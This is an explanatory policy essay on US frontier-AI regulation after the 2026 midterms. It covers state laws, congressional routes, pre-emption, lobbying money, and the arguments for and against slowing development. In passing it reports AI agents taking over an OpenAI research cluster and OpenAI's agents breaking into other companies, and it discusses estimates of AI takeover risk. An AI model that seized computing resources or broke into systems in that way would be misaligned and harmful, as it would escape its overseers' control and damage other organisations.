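California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI safety. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, thinks industry lobbying badly weakened the California and New York laws. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he says California's SB 53 makes a company publish a safety policy "even if it's garbage". From 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the policy to be detailed, but nobody outside the company has to check whether it is good or whether the company follows it.

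More state laws may follow. The Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

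### What Congress could do quickly

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, proposes four ways for Congress to make progress despite the veto. 80,000 Hours (2026) published his plan ten days after the election.

The first is to pass measures that both parties already like. Wiblin thinks some of these could get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, including tighter controls on chip exports and a rule that companies must stop China from stealing their model weights. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and "kill switches", which are technical means of shutting down an AI system.

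Congress could also attach AI measures to bills that a president would find it hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill and the 12 bills that fund the government. Wiblin would use one of these bills to pay for a larger CAISI, the government's AI testing body. Senators could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they find unacceptable. With only 44 Republicans, the Senate cannot confirm a nominee without the votes of at least six Democrats and the vice-president's casting vote. Committees could make company staff testify under oath without needing the president's signature.

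The table gives rough estimates of how soon each measure could take effect. They assume the separate bills pass by mid-2027, which would be fast for Congress.

| Measure | Most likely route | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to companies under oath | Committee hearings | January 2027 |
| Tighter chip export controls | Defence bill, December 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Separate bill, or an amendment to a must-pass one | Mid-2027, as soon as the bill becomes law |
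| Incident reports | The FRONTIER Act or a narrower bill | Late 2027, after officials define what counts |
| A larger CAISI | The budget for the year from October 2027 | 2028, after hiring |
| Outside audits | The FRONTIER Act | 2028, because there are few qualified auditors |
| Model weights secure against foreign states | Separate bill | 2028 or later |

If companies automate AI research during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, only the first few of these would be in place by then.

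Chip controls are the furthest along of the federal proposals. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the defence bill, which the outgoing Congress is still negotiating. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and prevent Chinese companies from using them remotely. Licensing records released in November strengthened the case for controls by showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November the department issued its own rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres.

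Wiblin suggests that Congress require companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. If companies can't yet keep out state-backed thieves, as the Institute for Progress believes, the rule would pause frontier training until they had rebuilt their security. Members of Congress who want to protect American technology from China might vote for the rule even if they would reject anything called a pause. But Trump opposes pacing, so he might veto it once companies explained its effect to him.

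Hearings would produce information sooner than any statute. Wiblin would ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training and with how much computing power, whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests, and what happened when a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. Members could ask about commercially sensitive details in private. But testimony covers only events up to the hearing, so Congress would still need reporting rules to learn about later ones.

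Disputes between committees could delay the separate bills. The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors split up the draft because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. The parts assigned to the science committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

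The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants one body in charge in the executive branch as well. *My open letter to Congress about AI* lists this among seven steps for the first 100 days, along with pre-release safety reports to the government, according to ANI's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety* (2026).

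Wiblin doesn't think his four routes are enough. He wants the AI race to slow down while models are near human level, so that companies have time to test them and improve their alignment methods. He sees no supermajority in Congress for that yet, and wants California to act in the meantime.

### Brundage's case for triage

Brundage wrote before the election, when he still hoped for a federal compromise in 2026. He argues that governments wasted 2025 and can no longer do everything well. He says they should aim to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort they would have made if AI had progressed more slowly and they had started earlier.

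He would concentrate on the worst outcomes, such as an AI-assisted pandemic that kills billions, an AI takeover, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. He expects society to fail to prevent some lesser but still terrible outcomes, including mass unemployment handled unjustly and attacks that kill thousands or millions. He also lists cheap protections that governments neglected in 2025, such as advance orders for vaccines and repairs to widely used open-source software.

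Brundage would triage audits by limiting them to at most a few dozen leading companies and a narrow set of risks, because there aren't enough qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies for every kind of danger. He agrees that the 70th most capable company may be dangerous in a year or so, but he is more worried about whether the seventh is managing its risks well.

Triage is sensible if most of the danger lies with a few companies. That is certainly true of automated AI research, which takes a great deal of computing power, but it is less true of biological weapons or hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so a company low on the auditors' list could soon offer what an auditor had stopped a leading company from releasing. Triage can delay those dangers by some months, and the vaccines and software fixes have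 to be ready by the end of that time.

The 80% figure is an aspiration. Brundage doesn't claim to have calculated it, and he admits it may not be possible. But his argument helps to rank the items on Wiblin's list. Requiring five or ten companies to report incidents and accept auditors would do more to reduce the risks he cares about most than another hundred state laws on less urgent subjects.

### The case against new regulation

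The Cato Institute welcomes the likely veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, it argues that divided government will prevent heavy-handed regulation and leave room for narrow laws that address voters' worries without obstructing a very promising technology. It is at least as worried about the president as about AI, because a president with the power to shut down dangerous models could also use it to shut down a model whose answers he dislikes or punish a company he has quarrelled with.

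This is a serious objection to one part of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use would fill the gap in Europe's AI Act. But an appointee of Trump would hold the suspension power until at least January 2029, and Trump's defence secretary has already threatened to use another statute against Anthropic.

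To limit such powers, Cato would require the government to justify a shutdown to a judge, and would have the law define catastrophic risk as precisely as possible. It points to a draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers, which defines such a risk as materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Whether harm has reached that threshold can be checked afterwards, but someone still has to judge beforehand how likely it is, and that judgement leaves the most room for abuse. Review by a judge would help, but the judge would have to rely heavily on the government's own experts, and an emergency may not leave time for a hearing.

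Cato acknowledges a trade-off between speed and protection from abuse. Its argument is much weaker against whistleblower protection or incident reports, which give officials information but no power to stop anything.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. 80,000 Hours describes him as very sceptical of most proposals for governing AI. He nevertheless thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he takes the threat of AI-designed weapons seriously. In an interview before the election, he told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to impulses that come from the people.

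A government that waits for a disaster before acting will know more about the problem and have a mandate to deal with it. That works if society can survive the first disaster and learn from it. People who expect a misaligned superintelligence don't think there would be a second chance. For smaller dangers, governments already have plenty to react to. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, so even a purely reactive government could now require companies to report such incidents.

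The political fund Leading the Future puts more weight on America's position in the world. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt said in September that the US has "an enormous opportunity to continue leading the world in AI", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He wants the country to do this by embracing innovation and "responsible policies" that protect workers and families.

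How much regulation would reduce the American lead over China depends on the rule. If China is about eight months behind, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a law that delayed each American model by two months could shrink the lead by a quarter. Filing an incident report would cause almost no delay. Better security and tighter chip controls should extend the lead, so anyone whose priority is the race with China has good reason to support the first items on Wiblin's agenda.

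### One national law or fifty

The technology industry's main request is pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said at a debate on 1 December that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. For example, some laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He also warned that small businesses would bear especially heavy costs and that some services might leave difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

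CCIA's economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so almost all of the estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

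These costs are a better argument against a patchwork of rules on everyday uses of AI than against rules for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, roughly thirty times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took, and no small business does that. The bill would also leave in place most of the state laws that small businesses have to follow, including those that regulate people who use AI and those that protect children.

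The administration has tried several times to get round state laws without a statute:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws he considered onerous.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

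The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court could rule on suits against it. EPIC says the new version drops many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

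Obernolte and Trahan's draft from June would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". METR reported in November that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would double ten times in three years. A federal law that replaced stricter state ones would therefore have to be good from the start, or easy for officials to update.

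On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor pre-emption, under which federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter ones. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to develop new models, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, has a similar view of how federal and state governments should divide responsibility. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the association would leave national risks to Washington and let states govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee.

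A floor would suit people who want California to move first, but it would give the industry much less certainty. It could also be unclear which law is stricter. If a state demanded incident reports within 24 hours but from fewer companies, a court would have to decide whether that was more protective than the federal rule.

### Voters and money

The exit polls look very favourable to regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that about two in three voters in NBC's poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 56% considered AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also cites a finding that 67% think AI is advancing too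 quickly and 2% too slowly.

It is easy to read too much into the 56%, because the question asked about AI and data centres together. Someone angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. NPR describes an election about the cost of living and perceived corruption, and Wiblin himself ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth cause of the backlash. Support for safety rules is broader and more relevant, though people who favour rules in general can still disagree about a particular bill.

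Two political funds with money from AI companies or their leaders opposed each other on the issue. NDTV Profit reported these figures in the first days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others |
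| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its biggest success came in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The victory cost it a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested. Some of the candidates it supported have since endorsed regulation.

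Money may still matter more now that the voting is over, because blocking a bill takes far fewer legislators than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The fund intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Anthropic's presence on the other side raises a different worry, regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A leading developer can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor. The 10^26 threshold reduces this problem because it exempts most newcomers, but it doesn't stop the biggest companies from influencing what the audits cover or who carries them out.

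### Drafting for the next emergency

Wiblin guesses that it would take another shock at least as alarming as the July hacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. The shock might be an AI that interrupts services ordinary people use or, in the worst case, an AI-caused pandemic. Legislators who know little about AI would then be writing laws within days, under pressure from a furious public, and he expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan. He wants people to draft good bills now, while they have time to think.

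That is prudent, but it can't be the whole plan, because the warning might never come or might come too late to act on. Frightened legislators might pass a bad bill just because it is ready. Cato's concern about executive power would be most justified in those weeks, so anyone drafting an emergency bill should include the judge and an expiry date from the start.

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations to review companies' safety work. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, reports hearing of draft conditions under which these organisations would have to be for-profit, avoid recent employees of frontier developers and take no money from funders connected to them. He fears that such rules could exclude established evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit. The last two conditions are meant to keep auditors independent, but the for-profit requirement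 could make them less so, since a firm that depends on fees from the companies it audits has a reason to keep them happy. ethanelasky adds that few voters or politicians have strong views on these clauses yet, so a small number of well-informed people could still change them.

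## Why the organisations disagree

Timelines explain only part of the disagreement. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, yet MIRI would stop development now, while the AI Futures Project would first let AI reach the level of the best human experts. Winter and Bullock plan for transformative AI within ten years and do not ask for a slowdown. Plan A's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover under one of the alternative plans range from 20% to 70%, even though the people who made them worked on the same scenario.

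The table gives each group's stated answers to six other questions. A dash means that no clear position was found, though the group may have stated one elsewhere.

| Proposal | After AI automates research | Alignment | China | Who might abuse power | How long restraint could last | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Far superhuman AI within months or a few years | Developers are not on track to solve it | Would join once it understood the danger | Present course is riskier than a treaty | Potentially decades | The will does not exist yet |
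| ControlAI's bans | — | No solution in sight | Has no interest in superintelligence; deter it if it refuses a ban | — | Monitoring may become impossible within a few years | National bans can come first |
| Plan A | Superintelligence within about a year | AI researchers might solve it in a few years | Would agree, because it is behind and fears losing control | Company executives and presidents | A complete stop might collapse within a decade or so | 3–15% chance of adoption |
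| Pacing (employees' letter and Amodei) | Capabilities might outrun control | — | Limit chip exports, then seek global agreements | — | — | Companies move first, governments later |
| Institute for Progress | Evidence of acceleration was mixed in August 2026 | Danger is plausible, not established | A bigger American lead would bring leverage | One company far ahead, or a misused regulator | — | Begin with low-regret measures |
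| Institute for Law and AI | Nobody knows | — | — | Governments, so no new emergency powers | — | A treaty is unrealistic for now |
| Mutual sabotage (MAIM) | — | — | Would sabotage an American bid for dominance | — | Doubtful that anyone could verify a moratorium | — |
| RAND's Rideout | Uneven progress, so perhaps a long transition | — | Belief in a first-mover advantage is itself a danger | — | — | Governments have little influence on the pace |
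| AI as normal technology | Outside bottlenecks will prevent superintelligence | Unsolved, but other controls can manage much of the risk | — | Companies that restrictions would protect | One leak could defeat a restriction | Resilience needs many agencies to cooperate |

The European proposal for an AGI Preparedness Report is missing because the report itself would have to answer several of these questions.

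### Speed and alignment

The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* answers a critic who doubts, among other things, that the American economy could grow by 50% in 2032. One of the plan's authors wrote in the discussion underneath that the central disagreement is whether AGI and superintelligence are real, and that almost everything else follows from it. This author uses "superintelligence" to mean vast numbers of AIs that think 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people and can model things too complicated for any human. A reader replied that critics usually accept such abilities and only doubt what an AI could do with them in the world.

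If the reader is right, agreeing on a date would not resolve much of the disagreement. Someone might expect companies to automate AI research in 2027 and still expect factories, clinical trials and laws to hold back the effects for years. That delay would leave time for the Institute for Progress's danger thresholds or RAND's new defences to work. Plan A's author suggested that people forecast specific capability milestones, which would at least show whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how quickly it will affect the world.

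How long a plan must slow AI development depends on how its supporters think alignment can be solved. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) defends slowing AI when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but says he is speaking only for himself. Like the AI Futures Project, he would use the extra time mainly to have AI do alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, think today's people are not clever enough to solve the problem, and would use the time to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research.

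A three-year pause is therefore valuable if AI can do the alignment research, and nearly useless if only enhanced humans can. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for a long halt on these grounds, and suggested that we may be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. One of the plan's authors doubted that enhancement could reach most people even in 60 years, and pointed out that a clever minority might build superintelligence sooner.

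### Whether China would hold back

If racing is dangerous enough for everyone, a country may do best to hold back as long as its rival does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Your best choice then depends on how bad you think a world led by your rival would be. Suppose a future led by your own country is worth 1, a future led by your rival is worth *t*, and the future if neither rushes is worth the average of the two. If the rival holds back, rushing gives you 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back gives you 0.9 × (1 + *t*)/2, which is better whenever *t* is above about 0.11. So if China held back, an American leader who thought a Chinese-led future was even an eighth as good as an American-led one would hold back too, while one who thought it no better than extinction would rush.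 If the rival is already rushing, rushing is better for you unless you value a future led by your rival more highly than one led by your own country.

This makes cooperation possible without making it likely. Carlsmith points out that a leader who doesn't believe in the extinction risk will race regardless.

An agreement would also have to specify who decides when development may continue. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator in confidence. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries, because the United States would assume that anything it showed to an international body would reach China, where a secret project could use it. Plan A avoids this problem by publishing nearly all research, but the leading country would then lose its advantage in algorithms. MIRI mostly avoids the problem by approving very little development.

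### How long restraint could last

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take from 17 months to almost four years. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI researchers might speed it up.

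MIRI's team uses almost the same rate and concludes that governments must restrict research as well as chips. Carlsmith concludes that governments should expect a few years of restraint and use them well. He fears that the surveillance needed to find secret research worldwide would itself be dangerous.

One contributor to Plan A would have governments rely mainly on heavily restricting the supply of chips, while letting algorithms improve slowly. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

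The AI Futures Project is not confident in its own deal either. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project estimates a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. It also gives Plan A at least a 70% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, so it must expect many of those cases to end without one.

### Power and political will

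Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A country can regulate AI and still have many AI companies, just as a national regulator can approve aircraft without building any. But there is no neutral regulator between countries, and enforcement may push governments towards a single joint project or towards one military power that polices everyone else. Restraint could also let authoritarian countries catch up. However, unrestrained development concentrates power too, and a slowdown would give societies time to strengthen their checks on power.

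The rules Carlsmith discusses would apply to his employer, so readers may suspect him of exaggerating these costs. But he also says in the essay that AI companies should have to prove their safety to a neutral third party before proceeding, in at least as much detail as nuclear power stations or airlines do.

Secrecy raises the same question about power. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted only vetted researchers to have access to advanced AI knowledge, with American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another asked what would happen if those researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know the method and could use it in secret. Publishing the method would prevent the two governments from monopolising it, but would also give it to everyone else.

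People who agree on all this may still disagree about what is politically possible. Winter and Bullock focus on measures a government might adopt soon. Carlsmith thinks political will could change drastically as AI starts to affect people's lives, and repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. He argues that a campaign with a small chance of success can be worthwhile if extra effort raises that chance enough. That is correct, but it doesn't show that a treaty is a better use of effort than whistleblower protection.

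### When early restriction is worth its cost

People with the same timeline can reach opposite conclusions if they estimate the terms of a simple calculation differently. Let *p* be the chance that severe danger arrives before later rules could work, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of that loss that early restriction would avert, and *C* the loss that restricting would itself cause. Restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*.

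When *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, restriction that would avert 30% of the loss is worthwhile if *p* is above 17%. If it would avert only 10%, *p* has to be above 50%. The table assumes that later rules would take three years, that severe danger arrives with transformative AI, and that the yearly chance of arrival is constant.

| Median wait for transformative AI | *p* | If restriction averts 30% | If restriction averts 10% |
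|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 65% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 6 years | 29% | Restrict | Wait |
| 24 years | 8% | Wait | Wait |

Whether two people agree depends more on how well they think restriction would work than on whether they expect a wait of two years or six. Two people who both expect six years disagree if one thinks China would comply and the other thinks secret projects would undo most of the benefit.

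The formula treats restriction as something that can only help. If restriction also had a 5% chance of causing an equally large loss, such as a permanent dictatorship, its expected cost would double to 10 and the threshold would rise from 17% to 33%. Carlsmith lists other ways restraint could backfire, including a political backlash and a sudden release of progress built up during the pause.

The formula also leaves out what a government might learn by waiting. If the government could restrict AI just as easily next year, waiting for better evidence would often be sensible. But MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make restraint harder later, even for governments that wanted it. And the value of *r* depends on how rivals respond to the restriction.

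Delay also has a downside if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith estimates that the background risk of death is about 0.75% a year for the average person, and that the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1% a year. As a rough rule, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the background risk.

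Suppose the first year of delay cuts the risk from AI by two percentage points, and each further year cuts it by half as much as the year before. Someone who counted only the deaths of people now alive would stop after two years, while someone who cared only about the survival of civilisation would stop after five. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people now alive, assumes a background risk of 2.5% a year, which would make even the first year not worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and gives great weight to future generations, so he favours a delay of at least a few years. He also criticises campaigners who would continue a halt until there is something close to proof of safety, because the last small reductions in risk might take too long.

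### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project thinks many proposals look good only because nobody has worked through them in detail. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is doing what best serves its interests. A policy that passes may still be bad, but the group considers it a serious warning if nobody can write the story.

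The test is good at exposing vague aims. Anyone who proposes to "beat China" has to explain what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up. Retraining displaced workers helps only until the point in the story where AI can do the new jobs as well. The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, realised that much of the technology for checking compliance would not exist by then, and added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

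But the writer's assumptions can decide the result. In one example, an American company in 2027 has an AI that speeds up its research fifty-fold and may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Making companies legally liable for harm does almost nothing in this story, because the company still has to choose between losing control of its AI and losing its lead. In a story where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts would still be working after an attack, and the threat of lawsuits might make companies more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says the exercise lets people argue about which story is more plausible. RAND's Rideout strategy would likewise do well or badly depending on how fast the writer made AI capabilities rise, and the story wouldn't be evidence of how fast they will really rise.

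Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test Plan A "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". The AI Futures Project does not claim to predict that the plan will be adopted. That answers the objection for 2029, but the deal also needs cooperative leaders in both countries for the following decade. One of the project's readers doubted that national interest was any guide to what President Trump would do. An author replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting against his interests if it explains why he probably would.

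Readers also can't easily tell which details a plan depends on. Total research transparency is one of Plan A's four principles, yet one of its authors wrote in the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that the plan would also work with less openness. Detail can also mislead the writer, because each addition makes a story easier to imagine but less probable. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* reduces that danger by using five futures, though it can't follow each one as closely. A tougher version of scenario scrutiny would let a policy's critics choose the starting assumptions and make its supporters write what happens next.
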